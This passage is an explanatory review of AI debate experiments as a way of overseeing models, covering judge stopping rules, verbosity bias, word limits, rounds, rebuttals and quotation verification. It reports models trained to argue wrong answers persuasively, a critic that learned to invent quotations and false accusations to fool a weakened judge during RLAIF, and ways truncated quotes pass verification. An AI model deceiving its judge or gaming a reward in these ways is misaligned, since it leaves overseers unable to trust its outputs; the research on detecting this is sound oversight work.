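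The GPT-4 results are mainly of historical interest. They showed no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, partly because the model was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did. Members of the same group had this problem again when they asked non-programmers to judge arguments about the output of code. According to the *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges got 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates right. Debates again took fewer turns than consultancies (5.5 against 7.4 in one pilot and 7.6 against 8.1 in the other), but the dishonest consultants were too weak for the comparison to be a fair test of debate.

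### Judges who stop too early

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong judgment and labelled what went wrong. In 25% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. The figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%.

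These percentages describe a small number of debates. An accuracy of 84% over 154 debates leaves about 24 mistakes, so 25% and 8% of them are six and two debates. If one more round had corrected all eight without talking any other judge out of a correct answer, accuracy would have risen to about 90%, which is the most an extra round could have achieved on these debates.

The researchers labelled only the mistakes, so their analysis doesn't show how often judges stopped early in the debates they got right. If a quarter of those also ended after one round, stopping early was no more common in mistaken debates than in correct ones. Comparing short debates with long ones wouldn't show whether stopping early causes mistakes either, because judges choose to continue when a question is difficult. Long debates could therefore be less accurate even if every extra round helped.

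Michael and colleagues propose requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the opening statements, and again whenever they change sides. Alternatively, the score could reward correct answers more heavily. The compulsory round fits the last-turn argument well if the judge can still continue after it. If the debate always ended there, the debaters would again know which turn was last.

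The early stopping also suggests that the 0.05 penalty was not the only thing discouraging judges from continuing. Each round took time and effort, and Michael and colleagues think this may have been a further deterrent that they hadn't allowed for. The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever their scores, so the formal penalty affected only their leaderboard rank. Some judges did far better than others under the same rules. The two best, both members of the research team, made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. More careful judging might therefore prevent many errors without any change to the stopping rule.

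### What the study leaves untested

Judges decided when to stop in all four versions of the experiment, so the higher accuracy of human debate over consultancy is evidence for having an opponent but not for leaving the length open. The comparison with Parrish and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Their judges couldn't question the debaters and could skim the story, and both differences could have made debate less useful.

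The comparison with consultancy also has problems. The researchers developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and added the GPT-4 debaters in July. The mix of participants changed over this period. By the time regular feedback sessions began, the participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to judge consultancies, which may have increased debate's advantage.

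The study also did not measure whether debaters lied less because another round might follow. Testing this would require debates of the same length, some with an announced last round and some without, and a count of the false claims in each. The debaters would also need an incentive to avoid being caught. Michael and colleagues recommend open-ended debates mainly for training AI debaters, because a system that loses after its opponent exposes a lie can learn not to lie. A model that is only prompted to debate has not had this training and may ignore the possibility of a reply.

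### Later experiments with a flexible ending

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), a GPT-3.5 judge made the opposite mistake from the human judges by nearly always continuing the debate. GPT-3.5 also played both debaters, and the debates covered 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. The judge could end a debate after any round, up to a limit of five. It was told to finish in as few rounds as possible without losing much accuracy, but there was no numerical penalty for extra rounds. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers stayed close to even for four rounds and moved apart only in the fifth, when it was reminded that this was the last round.

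The extra rounds must often have added little. In one published transcript, both debaters used rounds three, four and five to repeat the beginning of the same quotation until they reached their 500-character limit. The judge asked for another round after the third and again after the fourth, then finished less confident than it had been two rounds earlier. Letting the judge choose the length is useful only if it can tell whether a debate is still producing information, and this model apparently couldn't.

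More recent work on flexible endings mostly concerns multi-agent debate, in which several models propose answers to a problem, criticise one another and combine their conclusions. The models are not assigned answers to defend, and stopping early is usually meant to save computation. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), for example, has a judge model score how closely the agents agree after each round. A statistical test on these scores then determines whether to stop the debate, continue it or report that the agreement is not decisive.

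Two studies that compare flexible with fixed debate lengths disagree. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained to decide when a debate should stop and to choose the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B debaters, it scored between 2 and 10 percentage points higher on five benchmarks when it could choose the length than when it only chose the answer after three fixed rounds. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) reports that short debates matched the accuracy of longer and adaptively stopped ones with less computation, and that most of the benefit came in the early rounds. Neither result is evidence for or against the last-turn argument, because the agents in these debates have nothing to gain from a lie that nobody can answer.

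## Whether longer arguments win regardless of truth

Letting each side write more in a turn leaves room for more evidence and objections, which can help the judge. But a judge may also favour an argument just because it is long. Word limits are partly meant to counter this verbosity bias.

Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters with a method called critique and refinement, in which a second model with access to the story criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but many were also much longer, because the debaters had added material to satisfy the critic. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge preferred longer ones.

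### A tournament between word counts

Six debaters competed in a tournament to test whether longer arguments win regardless of truth. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each entered in three versions, with instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. They debated 291 QuALITY questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. The tournament used the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records. Opponents also swapped answers and debated again, so neither gained from having the easier side. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the number of words they had been told to write.

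Khan and colleagues describe this as a preference for long arguments over "shorter, more truthful responses", but the aggregate ratings don't establish that, because they combine wins for correct answers with wins for incorrect ones. For the same reason, they don't show that judges become less accurate when both sides write at length.

The Elo formula given earlier shows why. Suppose that having the correct answer is worth 200 points and that writing 300 words instead of 100 is worth another 100 points, a number invented for this example. If both debaters write 100 words, or both write 300, the honest one wins 76% of the time, because any length bonuses cancel. That rate falls to 64% if only the dishonest debater writes 300 words and rises to 85% if only the honest one does. If these two mismatches were equally common, accuracy would average about 74%, only slightly below 76%. The bias lowers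 accuracy most when dishonest debaters consistently write more than honest ones.

This example assumes that extra words help a dishonest debater as much as an honest one, which may be false. An honest debater could use them to quote the passage that settles the question. A dishonest one could build a more elaborate story, but that would also give the opponent more to attack. Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers at each word count would show which side gains more from the extra words.

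The tournament also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. A 300-word argument can include far more of the hidden story than a 100-word one, so even an unbiased judge might find it more convincing. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that verbosity bias is difficult to separate from argument quality.

### Padding and newer judges

A cleaner test is to add words that carry no information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested how eight newer model judges reacted to a fixed piece of generic, harmless padding. They used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately difficult pairs of responses in which the judge has to pick the better one. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax judges. The padding contained no evidence or reasoning, so neither can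 explain the remaining effect.

The bias that motivated the word caps was much smaller in this study's stronger judges but had not disappeared. Swapping the order of the two responses also changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 12% and 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts.

These results may not carry over to debates, where an opponent can point out that an argument is mostly padding. Yang and colleagues also didn't test judges from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their figures don't show how much those companies' current models would favour a longer argument. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues still treated verbosity bias as a risk for model judges reading debate transcripts, based on earlier research. Until someone repeats the padding test on debates with current judges, equal length limits are an easy precaution.

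### How to enforce a word limit

Because models often missed the requested length, Khan and colleagues enforced their limit in four steps:

1. The prompt asks the debater for an argument of 100 words.
2. The debater writes three candidates for every draft that the selection procedure needs. Best-of-16 needs 16 drafts, so the debater writes 48 candidates.
3. A program rejects candidates with fewer than 70 words or more than 150.
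4. If fewer than 16 remain, the program fills the gap with rejected candidates and cuts any that are too long. If a cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation so that the software can still check it, and then marks the argument as truncated.

Consultants go through the same procedure with a target of 200 words and a permitted range of 140 to 300. The upper limit is firmer than the lower one because the program can shorten an argument of 180 words but can't lengthen one of 50. If too few candidates pass, the program may use a short one to make up the number.

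The permitted range still lets one debater write more than twice as much as the other. GPT-4-Turbo selects the drafts, and it favoured longer arguments when it judged the tournament, so it might pick drafts near the upper limit. But GPT-4-Turbo debaters stayed close to 100 words. Within this range, length doesn't seem to have decided the debates. Debaters that used critique and refinement tended to write more, but those that used best-of-N were more persuasive.

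Khan and colleagues also limited critics' feedback on debate arguments to 150 words and two bullet points, because debaters given five bullet points tried to act on every suggestion and exceeded their own word limit.

A limit stated only in the prompt can mislead anyone comparing experiments. The prompts in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* told debaters to write at most 100 words, including quotations, and to keep the quotations under 100 words. The researchers enforced neither limit, and only a separate 500-character cutoff restricted length. In one published transcript, the first debater's opening argument breaks off mid-sentence after 87 words.

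Such a cutoff also affects content, because a debater planning for 100 words may leave its evidence until too late. In the same transcript, both debaters spent their openings restating and elaborating their answers and broke off without quoting the article. The judge then had to ask for specific evidence.

Without a cutoff, a word limit in the prompt favours whichever debater ignores it. If the prompt asks for 100 words, GPT-4-Turbo will write about 100, while Claude 2.1 may write 170 and win partly because its argument is longer. Similarly, when researchers compare two prompts for one model, a new prompt may seem to produce better arguments when it has only made the model more likely to exceed the limit. Two copies of a model with the same prompt should exceed it by similar amounts on average, so the judge's accuracy may not change much, but the judge will still have read longer debates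 than the stated limit suggests.

Enforcing length limits matters especially when researchers use win rates to improve debaters. Khan and colleagues recommend optimising for Elo rather than judge accuracy, partly because calculating Elo doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But if the judge favours longer arguments, writing more may be the easiest way to raise an Elo rating, unless a firm cap prevents it.

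### Short and long arguments before human judges

People may react to length differently from language models. Khan and colleagues ran smaller human experiments for five weeks before their main one, with no enforced word limits in the first four weeks. In the fifth, they required arguments of 80 to 110 words in short debates and 300 to 350 words in long ones. A three-round debate therefore came to about 500 to 650 words in the short condition and 1,800 to 2,100 in the long one. The judges made 578 judgments on 32 questions, all from finished transcripts.

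This experiment addresses a question the tournament left open, because both debaters wrote at the same length. If long arguments made the truth harder to find, accuracy should have been lower in the long condition. Across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which varied in their models, prompts and word limits, human accuracy in debates with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. Any effect of length was therefore probably no more than a few percentage points.

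An effect of that size would be hard to detect with only 578 judgments, which cover both debate and consultancy. If they were split evenly between the two protocols and the two lengths, each combination would have about 145. At an accuracy near 89%, the margin of error on the difference between short and long debates would be about seven percentage points either way. The true margin would be larger because judgments about the same question are not independent. The experiment could have revealed a large drop in accuracy from longer arguments, but it can't establish that 100 words and 300 words are equally good.

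It also doesn't show whether people have a verbosity bias. To test that, the researchers would have had to give one debater 100 words and the other 300, as they did with the model judge.

Khan and colleagues surveyed their 21 judges shortly before the length experiment, and 16 replied. Nine of the 16 (56%) said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and another six said that length made no difference. But judges can find an argument easier to judge without judging it correctly, and these judges had not yet compared the two enforced lengths. Some may have preferred longer arguments because they have more room for quotations, which 13 of the 16 said they mostly relied on to decide.

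Some evidence also favors keeping debates short. When the researchers reviewed the wrong judgments from the main experiment, they found that in 25% of them the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence. Those debates typically had only about 600 words, and a transcript three times as long would give an inattentive judge more to miss. However, only 12% of debates ended in a wrong judgment, so these errors affected about 3% of all debates. Even a length limit that eliminated them would raise accuracy by at most three percentage points.

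### Equal word totals for debate and consultancy

Length can also distort comparisons between debate and consultancy, because under equal limits per turn a debate gives the judge twice as much argument.

In their sixth human experiment, which used 16 questions and 318 judgments, Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per argument and debaters 150 to test whether the extra text in debates explained debate's lead. Debate still outperformed consultancy, as it did in every human experiment that included both, so transcript length can't fully explain its advantage. But the researchers also changed the debaters' prompt and selection method for the sixth experiment, so comparing it with the fifth doesn't show how much the extra text had contributed.

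They kept the equal allowances for the main experiment. It was much larger than the sixth, so it is better evidence that debate has an advantage at equal length.

A debate and a consultancy can have the same word total but give the judge different evidence. In a debate, half of the words go to someone who benefits from revealing the evidence against a wrong answer. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can use all 900 words to support it and leave out every passage that contradicts it. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A higher word limit wouldn't solve this, because it would give the consultant no more reason to reveal the evidence.

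Elasky and colleagues tried a related control on programming problems, adding a second independent consultant so that the judge had more expert help but still no critic. With the pair of models for which debate had improved the judge's verdicts on these problems, the judge still did worse with two consultants than with debate. They designed this test to match computing effort rather than the number of words, so it doesn't replace the experiment with equal word limits, but it does suggest that more advocacy alone doesn't help a judge as much as a critic does.

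### Drafts the judge never reads

A word limit restricts how much the judge reads but not how much work the debaters put into it. With best-of-16 and three candidates per draft, two debaters write 288 candidates over three rounds, and the judge sees six of them. The debaters can therefore become more persuasive without taking more of the judge's time.

If the scores of a debater's drafts are independent, the best of N drafts will on average score higher than N/(N + 1) of the drafts the debater might have written. This is 50% for a single draft, 80% for the best of four, 94% for the best of 16 and 97% for the best of 32, so most of the benefit comes from the first few drafts. GPT-4-Turbo debaters stopped improving after 16, although Khan and colleagues note that the 32-draft version also used a setting that made its wording more random, which may have hurt its arguments.

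As the number of drafts to select from increased, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The same pattern appeared when the researchers looked only at Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo and varied only the number of drafts, without critique and refinement.

Khan and colleagues suggest that choosing among many attempts does little to improve a consultant's defense of a correct answer, because training has already made the models good at this. Defending a wrong answer is harder for them, and the extra attempts let them find a deceptive approach that works. A judge who can't tell whether the consultant is defending the correct answer will then make more mistakes.

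It is less obvious why selection helps in debate, where the honest advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Scores again varied more among the dishonest debater's drafts than among the honest debater's, so discarding the weak ones should have helped the dishonest side. One possible explanation is that the scoring model rates each draft against a stock one-line reply, while in the debate an opponent can attack it. A misleading draft may score well and still fail once the honest debater, who also chooses from 16 drafts, responds.

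The benefit also depends on which model does the scoring. When Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, a GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less reliably with debater skill. The researchers' explanation is that different arguments persuade the two models, so the scorer no longer chose the drafts that worked best on the judge. But the scorer and judge don't have to be the same model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the scorer, accuracy also rose with debater skill for judges based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

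Extra drafts can't fully make up for a weaker model. In a later human experiment with 519 judgments, the debaters were GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts and Claude 2.1 with four. Model judges had rated them at −60 and 79 Elo, compared with 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts. Human judges were less accurate with either debater than in any experiment with GPT-4 models. Their accuracy was about the same with both, despite the large difference in ratings. Accuracy under the same word limit can therefore vary considerably with the model that writes the arguments and the number of drafts it discards.

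## Whether more rounds help the honest debater

A longer turn gives a debater more room to argue, while an extra round also lets each side answer the other. These replies may help the honest debater expose a lie, or they may give the dishonest one another chance to confuse the judge.

### Two early experiments with human judges

The earliest evidence comes from a pair of experiments on QuALITY, one without replies and one with them. For the first, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who produced 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, half for correct answers and half for incorrect ones. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three excerpts. Writers earned $0.10 when a judge chose a correct answer they had argued for and $0.50 when a judge chose an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The two arguments on each question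 were independent and did not respond to each other.

The 194 judges worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and had 90 seconds per question with access to the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, excerpts and arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best distractor. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. Excerpts also helped on the remaining questions, and judges who read the arguments as well again did slightly worse than those who saw the excerpts without them.

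The second experiment added one reply. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to attack the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. The judges had five minutes for each judgment, again with the story available. They answered once after the opening arguments and once after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain. The bonuses at first made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised that threshold to 75%.

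The table gives the share of correct answers among judgments in which the judge didn't abstain.

| Abstaining pays below | Judgment | Excerpts only | Excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | after openings | 81% | 78% |
| 60% confidence | after counter-arguments | 81% | 78% |
| 75% confidence | after openings | 82% | 82% |
| 75% confidence | after counter-arguments | 83% | 83% |

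None of these differences was statistically significant. With the stricter bonuses, judges who read the arguments abstained less the second time, which raised their correct answers from 60.6% to 64.7% of all their judgments. But judges who saw only excerpts improved almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on reading a rebuttal.

### Why the arguments did not help

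Michael and colleagues blame the lack of refutation, since debaters who face only one reply never have to defend a claim for long. The second experiment is weak evidence against this, because a first rebuttal should have helped a little if the lack of refutation was the problem. In a checked sample, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the argument they attacked. However, nobody could respond to the counter-arguments, so a false rebuttal of a true argument went unanswered.

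A rival explanation is that the judges didn't need the debaters because they had the story. After the first experiment, 91 judges described how they had worked. Fifty-one said they used the arguments, and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. The other 19 gave no clear answer. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

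Completion times also suggest that many judges gave the arguments little attention. The median judge took 54 seconds with excerpts alone and 57 with excerpts and arguments. Two 500-character arguments total about 170 words, which would take most people more than half a minute to read. Judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story.

The 90-second limit probably wasn't the main problem. In pilot tests, limits between 60 and 120 seconds made little difference to accuracy, and the second experiment had the same null result with a five-minute limit. Judges could look at the story in both experiments, but not in the later one by Michael and colleagues.

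Parrish and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline. They compared debate with excerpts chosen by writers on both sides, which already give the judge much of what a debate provides, whereas Michael and colleagues compared it with a single expert who was often defending a wrong answer. The null results from Parrish and colleagues show that written arguments added nothing to the excerpts. They don't show that two opponents are no better than one expert, so they are compatible with what Michael and colleagues found.

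To choose between the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the judge's access to the story and the number of rounds separately. If the explanation is refutation, extra rounds should help even a judge who can read the story. If it is access, a single round should already help a judge who can't. The result would also depend on the questions, because later rounds would add little on easier ones, where one quotation could settle the debate. Michael and colleagues made this unlikely by keeping only questions that annotators said needed more than a sentence or two of context.

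### One to six rounds with model judges

Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy for up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16 and several models as judges. In debate, judges did best after one or two rounds. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became much less accurate after the second round, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its inability to weigh a growing transcript. The GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

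With 400 questions and an accuracy near 76%, the standard error is about two percentage points. A small benefit or harm from extra rounds for GPT-4-Turbo could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a large benefit could not.

Consultancy improved with more rounds. If c is how often the judge believes a consultant with the correct answer, and w how often the judge believes one with the wrong answer, then

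accuracy = ½(c + 1 − w)

As the judge asked more questions, both kinds of consultant became less persuasive, but accuracy still rose because w fell by more than c. For example, if c fell from 90% to 85% and w from 80% to 65%, accuracy would rise from 55% to 60%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the questions made the judge less inclined to accept whatever the consultant said. In a debate, the opponent already raises objections, which may be why further rounds add less.

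A comparison at three rounds therefore understates how well consultancy could do with more rounds, while the limit reduces debate's performance little, if at all. To measure how much an opponent helps, researchers could choose the best number of rounds for each protocol on one set of questions, then compare the protocols on another.

### Whether dishonest arguments get stronger or weaker

Khan and colleagues infer from these results that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on. But in the same study, GPT-4-Turbo also scored the drafts in best-of-16, and it gave the dishonest debater's drafts a lower chance of winning in each successive round, while the honest debater's chances rose.

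The inference works better for GPT-3.5-Turbo than for GPT-4-Turbo. Each debate has one winner, so when a judge's accuracy falls, the dishonest debater must win more often. But its arguments may not have improved. Suppose a judge who is right 75% of the time loses track of a long transcript and starts guessing on a fifth of the questions. Accuracy falls to 70%, and the dishonest debater wins 30% of debates instead of 25%.

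Both findings can therefore be true, because a strong model may find the dishonest side's later arguments less convincing while a weaker one gets confused. GPT-4-Turbo's steady accuracy means only that the dishonest debater won about as often in long debates as in short ones, so it isn't evidence that the dishonest debater grew more persuasive.

It is still odd that GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy didn't rise when its scores increasingly favoured the honest side. One possible reason is that the scores are probabilities, while accuracy counts only verdicts. If the honest debater's chance on a question rises from 70% to 90%, the verdict stays the same. Another is that the scoring model compares each draft with a stock reply, whereas the judge reads the opponent's real one. Asking the judge for a probability after every round of the same debates would show which explanation is right.

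The honest debaters may also have wasted their extra turns. Khan and colleagues examined the three-round debates that people had judged wrongly and found that in 26% of them the honest debater had failed to respond adequately to the opponent. Honest debaters also often repeated quotations from earlier rounds when the story contained better ones.

People might still benefit from longer debates. Of the 16 human judges who answered the survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. But Khan and colleagues tested different numbers of rounds only with model judges, so nobody knows whether more rounds would have made these seven more accurate.

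### Separating rounds from words

The six-round test doubled both the number of exchanges and the amount of text allowed. With two debaters and a cap of 150 words per turn, three rounds allow 900 words and six allow 1,800. The debaters can also show the judge twice as much of the story. When GPT-3.5-Turbo becomes less accurate, the cause could be the additional exchanges or the amount of text.

A clean test would fix the total and divide it into different numbers of turns:

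| Rounds | Transcript with 150 words a turn | Words a turn with a 900-word transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 450 |
| 2 | 600 | 225 |
| 3 | 900 | 150 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 75 |

If accuracy in the last column rose from one round to three, the likely reason would be that debaters could reply to each other. At six rounds, a 75-word turn might be too short to quote a passage and explain it, so a fall in accuracy could come from the short turns. The experimenter would also have to fix the total amount of quotation, or debaters might quote more in one version than in another.

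Another control would keep the number of words and turns the same but hide each debater's arguments from the other. Any advantage of ordinary debate over this control would then come from the debaters' replies to each other. None of the experiments described here included either control with two debaters and assigned answers.

The comparison of short and long arguments in the previous section kept the number of rounds at three and roughly tripled the words. Human accuracy changed little, so length alone is less likely to mislead people in a six-round debate. There is no matching result for model judges.

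People somewhat prefer longer arguments. In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that ten extra words raised an argument's chance of being chosen by about 1.2 percentage points, and an extra excerpt by 4.2, though the longer arguments may also have been better. Correct and incorrect arguments were about equally long, so this preference gave neither side much advantage.

### Adding and removing rebuttals

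Later experiments mostly compare a debate without replies to one with a rebuttal, which also contains more words. When they find no difference, the simplest explanation is that neither the extra words nor the replies mattered much, although one could have helped and the other hurt, cancelling out.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained separate models for one-turn and two-turn debates, and judges were equally accurate with both. In the one-turn version, neither debater could rebut the other, so a transcript had the same form as two independent consultancies side by side. Even so, judges did better with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent apparently taught the debaters to write more useful arguments.

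Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles, leaving only the proposed answer and the critic's opening position. For the model pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's opening position accounted for the whole improvement over consultancy.

Rebuttals may have led the weaker judges to check answers for themselves more often. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, had done so in 53% of them after a full debate and 25% after the openings alone. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 31% and 16%. The additional checking didn't make either judge measurably more accurate.

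In one recent experiment, a weak judge did benefit from a rebuttal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a fixed judge's verdicts to train a model on mathematics problems. The model played both a solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, who was rewarded when the judge rejected Alice's answer. They ran three versions of the training: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and one in which Alice could also answer Bob's criticism. The main risk was that Alice would learn to fool the judge without getting better at mathematics.

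With the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference in preliminary tests. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the version with a rebuttal kept the verdicts closest to the truth during training, and the version without Bob did worst. With the weaker judge and a rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate on new problems as she was with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

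The transcripts suggest why. When Bob had the last word before the handicapped judge, he routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could answer, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although she responded with capital letters and accusations as well as corrections. This partly supports the argument against an unanswered last turn, because Alice's replies limited the damage from Bob's lies, even though the prospect of a reply didn't deter him from lying.

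This result seems to conflict with the decline of GPT-3.5-Turbo, another weak judge, over six rounds, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. Kenton and colleagues added one turn to a very short exchange, and their debaters had learned through training which lies their judge would believe. A first answer to a false accusation may help much more than the fifth or sixth restatement of a disagreement.

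### Questions from the judge

Breaks between rounds also let the judge ask questions. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished transcript, even though the judge knows better than the debaters what is still unclear.

On 400 questions, every model judge was less accurate when the transcript included a judge's questions to the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo asked all of these questions. The other judges may have lost some accuracy because they were reading questions they hadn't chosen, but GPT-4-Turbo lost accuracy too. In preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of judge questions and left them out.

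Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to address a concern the judge raised in only 5% of the wrongly judged debates, so ignored questions don't seem to be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the opponent was already asking what the judge would have asked. A consultant has no opponent, so only the judge can press for missing evidence, and accuracy in consultancy rose over more rounds of questioning.

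These results don't cover debates in which judges can request a particular piece of evidence and keep the debate going until they get it, as they could in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. In a debate fixed at three rounds, a judge can ask for evidence at most twice, and a debater who answers poorly in the third round faces no follow-up. Michael and colleagues didn't test a version without questions, so their experiment can't show how much the questions contributed.

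### Speaking order

When debaters take turns, judges may favour whoever speaks second. Carro and colleagues avoided such debates because of a 2025 study, but that study used subjective questions. Judges have no fact to settle such questions, so they may rely more on the last argument.

This bias toward the second speaker is compatible with the 2024 result from Kenton and colleagues, who found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. If the honest debater speaks second in half of the debates, the bias helps them in that half and hurts them in the rest. The two effects nearly cancel, as with the length bonus in the previous section's example, so average accuracy barely changes.

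In the four-pixel game without precommitment, moving last raised the honest player's win rate by about 17 percentage points. An average over both speaking orders can hide a large bias like this. The bias would matter in training, because a debater might win by speaking last without learning to argue well. Researchers should therefore report results separately for debates in which the honest debater spoke first and those in which it spoke second.

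Simultaneous writing solves only part of the problem, because one argument still has to appear first on the page. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes reversed a verdict when the arguments swapped places, and could be more than 98% confident both times. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest such bias, while people reading debates had very little. Khan and colleagues therefore had the models judge every debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues also swapped the arguments, turning their 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

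### Rounds in panels of models

Research on panels of cooperating models also finds that most of the benefit comes early. *When Order Matters* (2026), a study of first-speaker bias in such panels, ran a pilot on 50 difficult science questions to decide how many rounds to use. The majority answer of three models improved mainly between the first and fourth rounds. Unanimous agreement also levelled off by the fourth round, after which the models had few disagreements left to resolve.

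Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, used a panel to decide whether models had given harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A critic looks for violations, a defender challenges the critic, and a judge gives the final rating. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa:

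κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the panel and the human labels agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A panel built from Qwen3-14B scored 0.733, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 0.759 judging alone. When Lin and colleagues varied the number of rounds, a few rounds gave most of the benefit.

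The critic and defender resemble opposing debaters, but their roles stay the same whichever side is right. The critic always looks for harm, so it is on the correct side only when the response is harmful. The critic and defender also give their own risk ratings, and each may accept the other's point. All three models can read the response and use the same five safety criteria, selected for each case before the discussion begins.

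The discussion can also stop when the critic and defender reach the same risk level or start repeating themselves, so a case may not use all the rounds allowed. Debaters with assigned answers can't converge like this. The dishonest one has to keep defending its answer even after the honest one has shown that the answer is wrong, and every extra round gives it another turn to do so.

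## What verified quotations do and what limiting them does

A judge in the hidden-text task can't check a debater's claims about the story unless the debater quotes it. Khan and colleagues say their results hold only for debates with verified quotes. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

### How the check works

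The debater puts each quotation between a pair of tags. Software searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string, ignoring punctuation and case, and labels it verified if it finds a match and unverified otherwise. Text in ordinary quotation marks gets no label, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. The debaters' prompt explains the check, warns that repeating a quote brings no advantage, and advises them to point out when an opponent's argument has no direct quotes.

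A verified label proves that the words occur in the story in that order. It doesn't show who says them, whether the speaker is lying, or what the next sentence says. The match can begin and end anywhere, so a debater could cut "Nobody believed that the captain was guilty" down to "the captain was guilty" and still pass. A question quoted as a statement would also pass, because the software ignores the question mark. A quotation that joined two distant passages would fail, because the combined string appears nowhere in the story.

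An earlier experiment at Anthropic used a similar check, and its transcripts show both weaknesses. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about hidden texts from QuALITY. In one debate, the honest debater quotes a line in which a character called Johnny laughs and asks an old woman why she is going to Earth. The debater first presents the line as his reaction to her trick with some family photographs, and later as his reaction to her deceiving some pirates. The line is labelled verified both times, so the label doesn't help the judge decide which account is right.

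The check can also reject good evidence. Radhakrishnan notes that strict matching treats a harmless copying error the same as an invented quotation. Another published debate is about where a man called Dan takes a companion in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a factory that makes time machines. The honest debater's best evidence is a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door, but it is marked unverified. All three of the dishonest debater's passages are marked verified, including one in which Dan says the factory exists. The honest debater argues that Dan was only pretending, but a judge who relied on the labels would have had more reason to choose the factory.

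### Judges who believed unverified quotes

Labeling quotes as verified or unverified helps only if the judge pays attention to the labels. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges at first believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones, despite their instructions.

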